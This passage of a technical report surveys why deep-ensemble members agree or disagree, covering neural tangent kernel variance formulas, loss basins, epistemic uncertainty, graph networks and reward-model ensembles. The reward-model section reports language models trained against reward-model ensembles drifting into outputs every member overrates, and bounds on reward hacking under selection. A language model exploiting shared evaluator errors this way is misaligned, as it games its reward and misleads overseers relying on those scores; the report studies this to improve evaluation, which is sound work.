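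Write X for the training inputs and Y for their outputs. If training continues until the squared error is zero, the trained function is

$$f_\infty(x) = f(x,\theta_0) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(Y - f(X,\theta_0)\big)$$

The first term is the random function the network computed before training. The last bracket contains that function's errors on the training set. The inverse matrix converts these errors into the correction each training point must contribute, allowing for the overlap between points. The factor $\Theta(x,X)$ determines how much each correction changes the output at x. At a training input, the total correction cancels the error exactly, so every ensemble member gives the right output regardless of its starting function. Elsewhere the cancellation is only partial, so some of the starting function remains in the output.

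He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate the part that survives by regrouping the terms:

$$f_\infty(x) = \underbrace{\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y}_{\text{same for all members}} + \underbrace{f(x,\theta_0) - \Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f(X,\theta_0)}_{\text{random leftover}}$$

All the disagreement comes from the leftover, which does not contain the training outputs Y. Replacing every training output with zero would therefore change the predictions but not the disagreement among members.

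To get the variance, let K(x, x') be the covariance of the starting functions at two inputs, and write Q for $\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f_\infty(x)] = K(x,x) - 2\,Q\,K(X,x) + Q\,K(X,X)\,Q^\top$$

With a single training input $x_1$, Q is the number $q = \Theta(x,x_1)/\Theta(x_1,x_1)$. If the starting function has variance 1 at both $x$ and $x_1$, and correlation ρ between them, the variance at $x$ after training is $1 - 2q\rho + q^2$. At the training input, q and ρ are both 1 and the variance is 0. Where q and ρ are both 0, the variance stays at its starting value of 1. With q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the variance is 0.68.

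In this formula, K describes the random functions the members start from, and Θ describes how training changes them. If one kernel is a multiple of the other, the formula reduces to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process. In the linear model K is α² times Θ, which is why Young's formula had a Bayesian form. In an ordinary network the kernels are not proportional because, as He and colleagues explain, Θ includes contributions from the weights of all layers, whereas K equals the contribution of the last layer alone. The starting function is therefore less random than a Bayesian prior with kernel Θ would require, so a standard deep ensemble cannot be interpreted as a Bayesian posterior, even at infinite width. Training only the last layer, or adding a suitable random function to each member, would make that interpretation valid.

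The formula also shows why regression members have different slopes. In a ReLU network without bias terms, scaling the input by a positive number t scales the output by t for any setting of the weights, so the gradients scale by t as well. The leftover at tx is therefore t times the leftover at x, and each member keeps its own random slope along the ray from the origin through x. But if the ray passes through a training input, the leftover is zero there and therefore everywhere on the ray, so the members agree along it, as they do at (10, 0) in the linear example. With bias terms, the scaling is no longer exact.

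### Finite width makes the kernel random too

At finite width, the gradient at the start differs from member to member, and so does the kernel. Two members with identical starting functions would still correct them differently. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out how much each source of randomness contributes. For hidden layers of width h, they divide the variance into these parts:

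- **Starting function.** This is the infinite-width variance above, with averages over random starts in place of the two kernels. It does not vanish as the network gets wider.
- **Random kernel.** This is the variance that remains if every member starts as the zero function, so that its prediction is its own random Q multiplied by Y. Unlike the starting-function part, it depends on the training outputs.
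- **Interaction.** This part exists only when both sources are present. It equals the variance of an ensemble with a fixed kernel and a new kind of random starting function, built from the original function and the random kernel.

There is also a covariance term, but no attempt was made to isolate it. The kernel, interaction and covariance parts all shrink in proportion to 1/h, and the remainder shrinks like 1/h². The derivation is for one hidden layer, with an informal extension to deeper networks. In ensembles of 100 models trained on 100 images each, the kernel and interaction parts fell like 1/h at every depth tested.

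Kobayashi and colleagues trained 300 linearised networks with 512 hidden units on a toy problem in the plane and mapped each part of the variance. The training points form a star, with a target of 1 for some points and −1 for others. The starting-function part depended on the distance to the training points and reached about 0.11. The kernel part depended on the angle between the query and the training points and reached about 0.03. The interaction part depended on both distance and angle and reached at most about 0.0003. A finite ensemble's disagreement therefore combines parts that vary across the input space in different ways, and the width of the network affects their proportions.

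Ordinary training changes the kernel, so the paper also had to show that the kernel and interaction parts of the variance remain after such training. For networks with one hidden layer, it proves that the variances of linearised and ordinary networks differ by at most the order of these parts. The proof assumes that the kernel changes by no more than the order of $1/h$ during training. Earlier work had proved only the weaker rate $1/\sqrt{h}$, although experiments support $1/h$.

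They then removed each source of noise from ordinary networks. To remove the starting function, they subtracted each member's initial output from its current output, so that every member began as zero. To remove the kernel noise, they gave all members the same starting weights, subtracted the shared initial output, and added the output of a second random network, different for each member and never trained. The following AUROC values use the variance between members as the uncertainty score:

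| Network and training data | OOD images | Ordinary ensemble | Only kernel noise | Only starting-function noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Clothing | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.988 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.930 | 0.873 | 0.943 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.455 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.884 | 0.791 | 0.864 |
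| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, squared error | House numbers | 0.863 | 0.880 | 0.841 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, squared error | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.823 | 0.829 | 0.784 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | House numbers | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.894 |

On MNIST, starting-function noise alone beats the ordinary ensemble and raises test accuracy from 95.7% to 97.5%. For the small convolutional network, the same change makes detection of house numbers worse than guessing. The Wide ResNet, a much larger convolutional network, does slightly better with kernel noise alone when trained on squared error. With cross-entropy, the differences almost disappear. The paper highlights improvements for the Wide ResNet at a lenient significance level of 0.2.

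These results show that the random start still affects detection after the training loss has reached almost zero, and that neither source of disagreement is better in general. Each makes the networks disagree in different regions of input space, and whether a given set of OOD images falls in those regions seems to depend partly on chance. In a further comparison on 1,000 training images, training on small random batches rather than the whole set at each step made no significant difference. In this setting at least, the starting weights mattered more than the order of the examples.

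### Disagreement as sensitivity to capacity

The kernel part has a further interpretation, which comes from a simpler model. A random-feature model is a network whose hidden layer stays at its random starting values, while only the output weights train. With D hidden units, it computes

$$h(x) = \frac{w_1\,g_1(x) + w_2\,g_2(x) + \dots + w_D\,g_D(x)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Each function $g_i$ is the output of one hidden unit, drawn at random and then held fixed, and the $w_i$ are the trained output weights. Each ensemble member draws its own hidden units. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) studies the case where D exceeds the number of training points N, so every member can fit the data exactly.

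Dern and colleagues proved that the average prediction of infinitely many such members equals the prediction of one model with infinitely many hidden units. Variance is the expected squared distance from the average, so the variance between members is the expected squared change in a member's prediction if that member became infinitely wide. If half the members predict 3 at some input and the other half predict 5, the infinitely wide model predicts 4 there, and the expected squared change is 1. They cite earlier experiments by Abe and co-workers on real networks, in which ensemble variance correlated strongly with the expected improvement from a larger model.

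Under one extra assumption, this quantity is also a conventional measure of uncertainty. If the features are Gaussian, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = v(x)\,\frac{Y^\top A^{-1}Y}{D-N-1}$$

where v(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process and A is the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, without noise. The query x affects only v(x), so the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the Gaussian process does. The scale is a different matter. Doubling all the training outputs quadruples the ensemble's variance and leaves v(x) unchanged. With 6 training points, going from 200 to 400 hidden units cuts the ensemble's variance roughly in half, since the divisor rises from 193 to 393.

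Without Gaussian features, even the ranking of queries by variance can fail. The paper's counterexample has one hidden unit and one training input. Let A now stand for the unit's value at the training input, and B for the part of its value at the query that is uncorrelated with A. To fit the training output, the output weight must equal that output divided by A, so the random part of the prediction is proportional to B/A. Suppose |A| is either 0.85 or 1.13, with equal probability, and B is nonzero only when |A| is small at one query and only when |A| is large at another. The Gaussian process variance is the same at both queries, but the average of B²/A² is 1.39 at the first and 0.78 at the second.

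Real ReLU features have such dependencies. If the inputs have few dimensions, a unit's values at enough training points determine its weights, and therefore its value everywhere else. In experiments with 6 training points and 200 ReLU features, the ensemble's variance and the Gaussian process variance had clearly different shapes across the input range. Dern and colleagues conclude that ensemble variance in general has no conventional interpretation as uncertainty, and advise caution in safety-critical uses.

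This result does not fully carry over to deep ensembles. The models it covers start with output weights of zero, so every member begins as the zero function and there is no starting-function part. Their predictions have the same form as the kernel part of Kobayashi and colleagues, a random Q multiplied by Y, which is why the variance depends on the outputs and shrinks with width. A standard network starts with random output weights, and in the wide-network theory its starting-function part remains at infinite width, so two infinitely wide members still disagree. Disagreement from that part can't be used to predict what more capacity would do.

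The authors tested the theory on networks trained to predict house prices in California, and the results agreed with it only in part. Once the members had more parameters than training points, the ensembles made predictions similar to those of one large network. However, two large ensembles resembled each other more closely than two large single networks did, which the authors had not expected from the theory. They suspect this is because large networks are less stable to train, but did not investigate.

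### Different basins of the loss

A more common explanation of deep ensembles is based on the shape of the loss. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) describe the loss over weight space as a landscape with many separate low regions, or basins. Training from different random starts leads to different basins, each containing a different function. Gillis and Trappenberg describe barriers of high loss between the basins. Most approximate Bayesian methods explore the area around a single solution, which would explain why deep ensembles outperform them. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), researchers commonly attribute the success of deep ensembles to their use of several basins.

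Fort and colleagues compared the weights and predictions of independently trained networks. The weight vectors were almost perpendicular, and the networks labeled some test images differently. When the researchers projected the predictions onto a plane, successive snapshots of one training run clustered together, while separate runs ended in different places. Ensemble members derived from a single run differed less in their predictions than independently trained networks did.

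The evidence from predictions is much stronger than that from weights. Two independent random vectors with a million coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.001, so the networks' weight vectors were already almost perpendicular before training. Reordering a network's hidden units also changes its weight vector a lot without changing its function.

The linear model also shows that ensemble members can disagree without being in separate basins. Its perfect solutions form a single flat region, and averaging the weights of any two members gives another perfect solution, yet the members still disagree with variance $\alpha^2\|Px\|^2$. Being in different basins may well increase the differences between real networks, but by itself it doesn't determine at which inputs those differences appear. The wide-network formula does determine this, but for an idealised network.

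Networks seem to settle into a basin early in training. *How Good is a Single Basin?* describes a 2020 observation that, after an early point in training, copies of a network can continue with different example orders and still end in the same basin, so that a straight line between their weights crosses no region of high loss. This fits the modest effect of example order in the experiments of Kobayashi and colleagues.

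The basin account also has a Bayesian version. Gillis and Trappenberg report Wilson and Izmailov's view that a deep ensemble approximates a Bayesian average over several basins, but add that the ensemble lacks the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods. The result of He and colleagues is a concrete reason for caution, because in the infinitely wide limit, where the distribution of trained members is known exactly, that distribution differs from the Bayesian posterior.

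### What the wide-network theory leaves out

The linear approximation's biggest omission is feature learning. It treats the gradients at the start as fixed features, and training only changes how they are combined. Real networks change their features during training to suit the labels, so the labels can affect where members disagree, which is impossible in the infinite-width formula. How much this matters depends on the setting. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Kobayashi and colleagues found that linearised networks reached 36.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.809 on scenes, while ordinary networks reached 39.7% and 0.789. The two kinds of network behaved similarly, but neither was a good classifier. Kobayashi and colleagues don't claim that the theory's assumptions hold for the far more accurate Wide ResNet.

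Another difference is that the formulas describe networks that fit the training data completely, whereas engineers often stop training early, when the error on held-out data no longer improves. Young notes that real ensembles therefore lie between the idealised regimes. Kobayashi and colleagues deliberately avoided early stopping in their experiments.

The two-weight example shows what stopping early does. The first weight approaches its final value exponentially, so at training time T a fraction $e^{-T}$ of its starting error remains. The variance at a query $(x_1, x_2)$ is

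$$\alpha^2\big(e^{-2T}x_1^2 + x_2^2\big)$$

At T = 1, this gives a variance of 13.5α² at (10, 0) and 9.1α² at (1, 3). Members now disagree more at (10, 0), where they would agree perfectly if fully trained. By T = 3, the variance there has fallen to 0.25α². An ensemble whose training stops early can therefore remain uncertain far out along a direction the data covers, but only because it has not finished learning from that data.

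Classification poses a more basic problem for the linear approximation. The cross-entropy loss with ordinary labels has no minimum at finite logits, because a larger gap in favour of the correct class always lowers the loss. The logits therefore grow without limit, and the weights eventually move too far for the approximation to hold, so the kernel changes. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* that either of two changes prevents this. The first is a penalty on the squared distance between the weights and their starting values, unlike ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The second is label smoothing, which gives every class a positive target probability, so that the loss has a minimum at finite logits. For example, with a target of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of nine others, the loss is lowest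 when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by log 91, or about 4.5.

Under either change, the trained logits follow the regression formula, with Y replaced by the logits that the network reaches on the training points. The starting function therefore still affects predictions away from the data. Plenk and colleagues used this result to sample the predictions of an infinitely wide ensemble directly, and these closely matched the predictions of networks that they had retrained from different starts. Their theorem assumes smooth activation functions and a bounded set of inputs, so it gives no guarantee as inputs go to infinity. It also does not cover the usual combination of ordinary labels and no penalty.

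The formula nevertheless suggests why classifiers may or may not split their votes far from the data. Consider two classes and a ray along which the logits have settled into straight lines. The slope of the gap between the two logits has a part s that all members share and a random part left over from the start, which is taken here to be Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A member votes against the majority only if its random part outweighs the shared one. The table gives the consequences for an ensemble of five:

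| Shared slope s | Chance that a member votes for the favoured class | Chance that all five votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| σ | 84% | 42% |
| 2σ | 98% | 89% |

A shared slope twice as large as the random variation is enough to make the ensemble unanimous in most directions of this kind, and its predictive entropy then goes to zero.

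## When ensemble members agree on inputs they know nothing about

Agreement between ensemble members can be reasonable. In the earlier linear model with two weights, every member gave the same prediction at (10, 0), which was correct if the true function was linear. But members can also agree where the training data contain no information about the answer. Young constructs an example of this that can be calculated by hand.

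### A label that the training data never reveal

The input X is either 0 or 1. A fair coin toss sets a hidden bit J before anyone collects data. At X = 0, every label is a fresh coin toss, independent of J. At X = 1, the label equals J. All the training inputs have X = 0, and the task is to predict the label at X = 1.

Even a million training examples give no information about J, so the best prediction at X = 1 remains 50/50, with an entropy of log 2, or about 0.693. Anyone who knew J could predict the label with certainty, so none of this uncertainty is aleatoric. The mutual information between J and the label is therefore 0.693 for any amount of training data. Observing a single label at X = 1 would remove this uncertainty entirely.

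In this example, the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual measure. The definition is the uncertainty that more data can remove, and Gillis and Trappenberg still use it, writing that epistemic uncertainty vanishes in the limit of infinite data. The measure, mutual information, classifies all 0.693 as epistemic. But more training data never reduce this amount, so the definition would make it aleatoric, even though the measured aleatoric part is zero.

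Defenders of the definition can reply that "more data" includes data from elsewhere, such as a label at X = 1. Young accepts this, but the definition then depends on which data someone is able to collect. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only a different source of data would remove. The difference matters for systems that respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of their usual data, which would not help at all in this example. The argument is therefore stronger against this common practice than against the definition.

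The problem can occur even when the training data include some inputs with X = 1. Suppose the label at X = 1 equals J only 90% of the time. The label's entropy given J is then 0.325, and the mutual information starts at 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If one training input in a thousand has X = 1, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of this mutual information remains on average after 781 examples.

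More data can even increase the mutual information. Suppose J and the label Y are independent coin tosses, so knowing J does not help predict Y and their mutual information is 0. If we then learn whether the two are equal, J determines Y and the mutual information rises to 0.693, although Y is as uncertain as before. Young found a smaller increase of this kind in a Gaussian process example, from 0.0115 with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32.

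### Training that converges to one best prediction

Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the version with 90% reliable labels, where the true mutual information is 0.3681. The ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, about a thousandth of the true value.

The disagreement disappears during training because every member converges to 50/50, which is the best prediction at X = 1 for anyone who doesn't know J. If the ensemble represented the two possibilities faithfully, half its members would predict 90% and the other half 10%, and its mutual information would be 0.368. The early estimate of 0.231 was not a better measurement, because it came from the random starting weights.

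The trained ensemble is not overconfident. Its predictive entropy at X = 1 stays near 0.693, and Young notes that such a predictor passes every calibration test. But it cannot distinguish ignorance from noise. The labels at X = 0 are also coin tosses, so predictive entropy is the same at both inputs and doesn't show which one is unfamiliar.

This collapse happens under the conditions that Young's theorem assumes: the training objective has a single best predictor, the networks can represent it, and training converges to it from any starting point. For the objective to favour one prediction at X = 1, training must include labels there. This holds when a network is trained on many datasets, each with its own J and labelled query at X = 1. The network takes a whole dataset as input and learns to answer its query. Half of the datasets have J = 1, so the network learns to answer 50/50.

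An ordinary deep ensemble trains once on one dataset. If every input in that dataset has X = 0, the loss does not depend on the prediction at X = 1, so no single prediction there is best. For example, if the members compute a logit b + wX, w keeps its random starting value, like the second weight in the earlier linear model. Depending on the scale of the starting values, the mutual information at X = 1 can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.693, and it matches the correct value only by chance. So the collapse theorem gives no reason to expect the members of such an ensemble to agree. The problem is that the size of their disagreement is arbitrary.

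### Ensembles of ensembles

Averaging can also hide disagreement, as Kirsch shows with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose every network is certain of one of two classes, and its random initialization makes either class equally likely. The mutual information between individual networks is then 0.693. Averaging the predictions within sub-ensembles of 64 networks typically gives a probability about 6 percentage points away from 50/50, and the mutual information between sub-ensembles is only about 0.008. As the sub-ensembles grow, their averages approach the same value and the mutual information goes to zero.

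The networks themselves still disagree as much as before, because the total splits exactly:

mutual information among all networks = mutual information between sub-ensembles + average mutual information within them

Larger groups shift disagreement from the first term on the right to the second, which nobody can measure from the averages alone.

Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, grouping them in seven ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. (The text and appendix give the architecture as Wide-ResNet-28-1, but a figure caption says ResNet-50.) As the groups grew, the mutual information on images of house numbers shrank and the AUROC slowly declined. Kirsch considers the decline modest, but large enough to lose the advantage over simple baselines such as a single network's confidence.

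Part of the drop in mutual information comes simply from reducing the number of groups from 24 to two, because the variance computed between two groups is on average only half the true variance. Anyone with access to all 24 networks can also avoid the loss by comparing them individually. The result therefore matters mainly if a single large network behaves like an ensemble that has already averaged its members. Kirsch proposes that this happens in wide networks, whose layers combine the outputs of many units.

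### Wider networks disagree less but rank inputs slightly better

To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the others had multiples of these numbers. The OOD images were pictures of clothing:

| Width multiplier | Mutual information on digits | Mutual information on clothing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
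| 4 | 0.0233 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| 32 | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The mutual information on clothing fell by half, while the AUROC rose slightly. Both could happen because the mutual information on digits fell even faster. On average, the mutual information on clothing was 5.7 times that on digits in the narrowest networks and 11.5 times in the widest. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can rise even when the scores fall.

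The size of the signal matters when the detector uses a fixed threshold. The average clothing score is above 0.15 for the narrowest ensemble and below 0.15 for the widest, so engineers using that threshold would have to choose a new one after changing the width. The size also matters when someone interprets the score as a measure of how much the model doesn't know, for example to decide whether more data are worth the cost. The improvement in ranking may not carry over to harder problems. Kirsch cites Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that OOD detection with similar networks got significantly worse on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST.

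It is less clear whether the wide networks contain hidden ensembles. Kirsch took a single network with 64 times the base width and learned ten masks, each switching off a different subset of its weights. The resulting sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width. But Kirsch trained the masks to differ, so the result shows that varied sub-networks exist without establishing that the full network averages over them. The extracted ensemble's predictive entropy was also worse at detecting clothing than the original network's. Kirsch calls the results consistent with the hypothesis but not proof of it.

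### Infinitely wide members are not identical

Kirsch connects the decline to neural tangent kernel theory, stating that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function whatever their starting weights, which would leave no disagreement between them. This is incorrect for standard networks. Infinite width removes the disagreement caused by random differences between the members' kernels, but part of each member's random starting function remains after training. The claim is correct if every member starts as the zero function, and nearly correct if the initial outputs are very small.

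The MNIST results look more like convergence to a positive value than a collapse to zero. The mutual information on clothing images stayed at 0.110 from 32 to 128 times the base width. If it had kept falling in proportion to 1/width, it would have dropped to about 0.03. This is only suggestive, because the networks used dropout and cross-entropy loss, which the formula does not cover.

### Graph networks that smooth over neighbours

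The architecture of some networks leads ensemble members to agree. Graph neural networks process data made up of connected nodes, such as road networks and molecules. In the common message-passing type, each layer updates a node with information from its neighbours, which tends to make predictions for neighbouring nodes similar. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested standard five-member ensembles of such networks on eight datasets and found that the members barely disagreed on any of them.

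The worst result was on PEMS, where the task is to predict traffic speeds at unmeasured points of a road network. The negative log-likelihood in the table penalizes both inaccurate predictions and unsuitable error bars, and lower values are better in both columns:

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bell curve everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
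| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant bell curve, but it was so overconfident that its likelihood was much worse. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the training points.

On the other datasets, the ensembles were better than the constant prediction but only slightly better than single networks. They assigned less than 1% more likelihood to the correct answers in classification and typically about 5% more in regression, compared with roughly 20% more in the computer vision studies the paper uses for comparison. These gains came mostly from averaging the predictions. On two of three regression datasets, combining the ensemble's mean with the variance of one randomly chosen member gave almost the same likelihood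 as the full ensemble.

Vieira and colleagues also tested two datasets under covariate shift, where the test inputs come from a different distribution from the training inputs. They trained on nodes whose neighbours have few connections among themselves, and tested on nodes whose neighbours have many. On the regression dataset, R² fell from 0.599 to 0.360, but the ensemble's likelihood gain stayed below 3%. On the classification dataset, the gain stayed below 1%.

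The members computed nearly the same function, even though they had not converged to the same weights. Averaging their weights generally produced a network worse than a single member, which suggests that they lay in different basins of the loss. Members can therefore agree even when they lie in separate basins.

The paper explains the agreement with a bound. It measures the roughness of the predictions by the sum of squared differences across all connections of the graph. If every member fits the training nodes exactly, the variances of the predictions, summed over all nodes, satisfy

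$$\text{total variance} \leq \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

where ρ is an upper limit on the members' average roughness, $E_{\min}$ is the lowest roughness that fits the training labels, and λ is larger the better the other nodes are connected to the training nodes.

In a row of three nodes with training labels 0 and 2 at the ends, a member that predicts b in the middle has roughness $b^2 + (2-b)^2$, which has a minimum of 2 at b = 1. Since λ = 2 here, if the members' average roughness is at most 2.5, the variance of their middle predictions is at most (2.5 − 2)/2 = 0.25. Members with smooth predictions can disagree only slightly between training nodes. This agreement is justified if the true values are smooth too.

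Uncertainty estimates can still be useful under the bound. On PEMS, a Bayesian network of the same family did slightly better than the constant prediction. The largest likelihood gain, about 14%, occurred on the Chameleon dataset, where connected nodes often differ, so members need rougher predictions to fit the labels. Even when the likelihood gain is small, the remaining disagreement can still rank inputs well, as the MNIST results illustrate.

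### Members that share their pretraining

Many ensembles consist of networks that were identical for most of their training. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model for a particular task. If all members start from the same pretrained model, they share whatever it learned, including its mistakes.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect with reward models, which score a language model's responses according to how much people would probably like them. The researchers pretrained five models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds for the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Accuracy on familiar data varied little among the 25.

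To see whether two reward models would make the same choice, they had each select the best of 64 candidate summaries of a Reddit post. By chance, two models would agree 1.6% of the time. The actual rates were these:

| Parameters | Different pretraining | Same pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 30.3% | 58.9% |
| 770 million | 26.0% | 54.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.2% | 43.3% |

Reward models with the same pretraining also scored each other's selections higher than models with different pretraining did. Among the largest models, the selected summary received an average score of 2.88 from the model that chose it, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. An ensemble made by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times therefore underestimates how questionable a selection is.

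Ensembles whose members had different pretraining selected better summaries. A separate, larger reward model rated the selected summaries above ordinary ones 85.3% of the time for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90.0% for ensembles with different pretraining. The ensembles used the average of their members' scores. Most of the benefit came from this averaging, and penalizing disagreement added little. Subtracting the standard deviation between members' scores lowered the 90.0% to 89.5%, though at the smallest size it raised the rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

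Even ensemble members with different pretraining shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to produce responses that an ensemble of reward models scored highly, and the responses drifted into patterns that all the members rewarded. About 50% of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. The researchers suggest that training moved the responses into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. They still recommend ensembles, which they think reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

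In some more recent designs, ensemble members share even more of the network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten reward models built on one copy of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The researchers partly trained the whole model, then froze it and trained only ten output layers of 2,048 weights each. The ensemble therefore has just 20,480 trainable weights and takes up about as much disk space as a single model.

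The drawback is that all ten members receive the same features. If the frozen model represents a strange response in the same way as a familiar one, each output layer gives both the same score, so the members disagree no more about the strange response than about the familiar one. The output layers can also become identical. If they train on the same human comparisons, which cover all 2,048 feature directions, and no output layer can rank every pair correctly, the usual loss for such comparisons has a single minimum. With enough training, all ten output layers would converge to it, much like the networks in Young's experiment.

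Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe what disagreement misses in general. Suppose each member's score equals the true quality plus an error that all members share plus an error of its own, with all these errors independent. For J members,

$$\text{error variance of the average} = \mathrm{Var}(\text{shared}) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{own})}{J}$$

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{own})$$

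The shared error does not appear in the second formula. Two ensembles of five illustrate the consequence:

| Variance of shared error | Variance of own errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

The members of the ensemble in the first row disagree far less, but their average score is less reliable. The scores alone cannot reveal the shared error. If five members all give a response 8 points, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every member's score 3 points too high.

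Selection makes the problem worse because it favours responses with large positive errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that when the system picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, the ensemble's average score exceeds the true quality of the selected response by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ in expectation, where v is the error variance of the average. The proof assumes that the errors have mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. For v = 1.02, the bound is 2.9 with 64 candidates and 4.1 with 4,096.

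Detecting an error that all members share requires an independent measure of quality, such as an exact test of whether an answer is correct. Noise in that measure looks exactly like a shared error, because it shifts the apparent errors of all members together. Using two measures with independent errors avoids this problem. Disagreement is still useful for measuring the errors that differ between members, which averaging reduces.

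### Exact Bayesian inference also depends on the prior

In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue that even an ideal Bayesian method, which keeps every function that fits the data, does not necessarily avoid these problems. In Young's example, the two possible rules agree wherever there are data, so the data cannot rule either one out. D'Angelo and Henning instead consider two candidate functions that differ everywhere, so data from a small region are enough to rule one out. This removes all epistemic uncertainty, even at inputs far outside that region.

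This certainty is correct if one of the two functions is the true one. But it means that Bayesian uncertainty does not necessarily indicate whether an input resembles the training data. Whether it does depends on the prior, which determines which functions are considered possible before training and how likely each one is.

For a Gaussian process, the kernel defines the prior. The exponential kernel from the beginning of the report gives every input x the same prior variance. The data then reduce this variance by a weighted sum of the kernel's values between x and the training points. D'Angelo and Henning compare this sum to an estimate of how densely the training inputs lie around x, which explains why the remaining variance is suited to detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

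An infinitely wide ReLU network has a different kernel, whose prior variance grows with the squared distance from the origin. An input near the origin therefore starts with relatively little uncertainty, even if no training data are nearby. In a two-dimensional regression problem with two clusters of training points, exact inference with this kernel gave uncertainties that followed the data less well. Finite networks showed a similar pattern under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that closely approximates the exact result, so crude approximation does not fully explain the poor fit.

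They also tested an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images per pair. The most uncertain test digit received a much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing, which shows only that the scores of the two groups overlap.

The best reply to this criticism, from the same paper, is that neural networks can have suitable priors too. An infinitely wide network with cosine activations has a kernel close to the exponential one, and its uncertainty in the two-cluster problem looked essentially the same. This gives a mathematical reason to trust such a network's uncertainty far from its data, for regression with few input dimensions. According to the paper, the comparison with density estimation probably breaks down as the number of dimensions increases.

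A prior that is good for detecting unfamiliar inputs may be worse for prediction. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with data from a periodic function. A prior that allows only periodic functions gave an average squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the exponential kernel, although both figures varied considerably between runs. With the periodic prior, data from a limited range determine the function everywhere, so uncertainty stays low far outside that range. If the function is periodic, the predictions there are reliable, but their variance can't be used to detect that the inputs are unfamiliar.

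## Training members to repel one another

Standard deep ensemble training does not prevent two members from learning the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, proposed training all members together with an extra force that pushes similar members apart. They argue that if members duplicate one another, adding more of them improves neither the predictions nor the uncertainty estimates.

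### The repulsive update

Let $w_i$ be the weights of member i, and let $p(w_i \mid D)$ be their posterior density given the training data D. It is high for weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. Each training step, with step size ε, changes the weights as follows:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon\left(\nabla \log p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}\right)$$

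The first term is ordinary training. It improves the fit and, if the prior is Gaussian, applies weight decay. Without the second term, the members would form a standard deep ensemble.

The second term is the repulsion. The kernel k measures how similar two members are, for example by

$$k(w_i,w_j) = e^{-\|w_i-w_j\|^2/h}$$

where the bandwidth h determines how far the repulsion reaches. The gradient of this kernel is $\frac{2}{h}(w_j-w_i)\,k(w_i,w_j)$, which points from member i towards member j. The minus sign in the update turns it into a push away from j. The denominator is the member's total similarity to the ensemble, including its similarity of 1 to itself.

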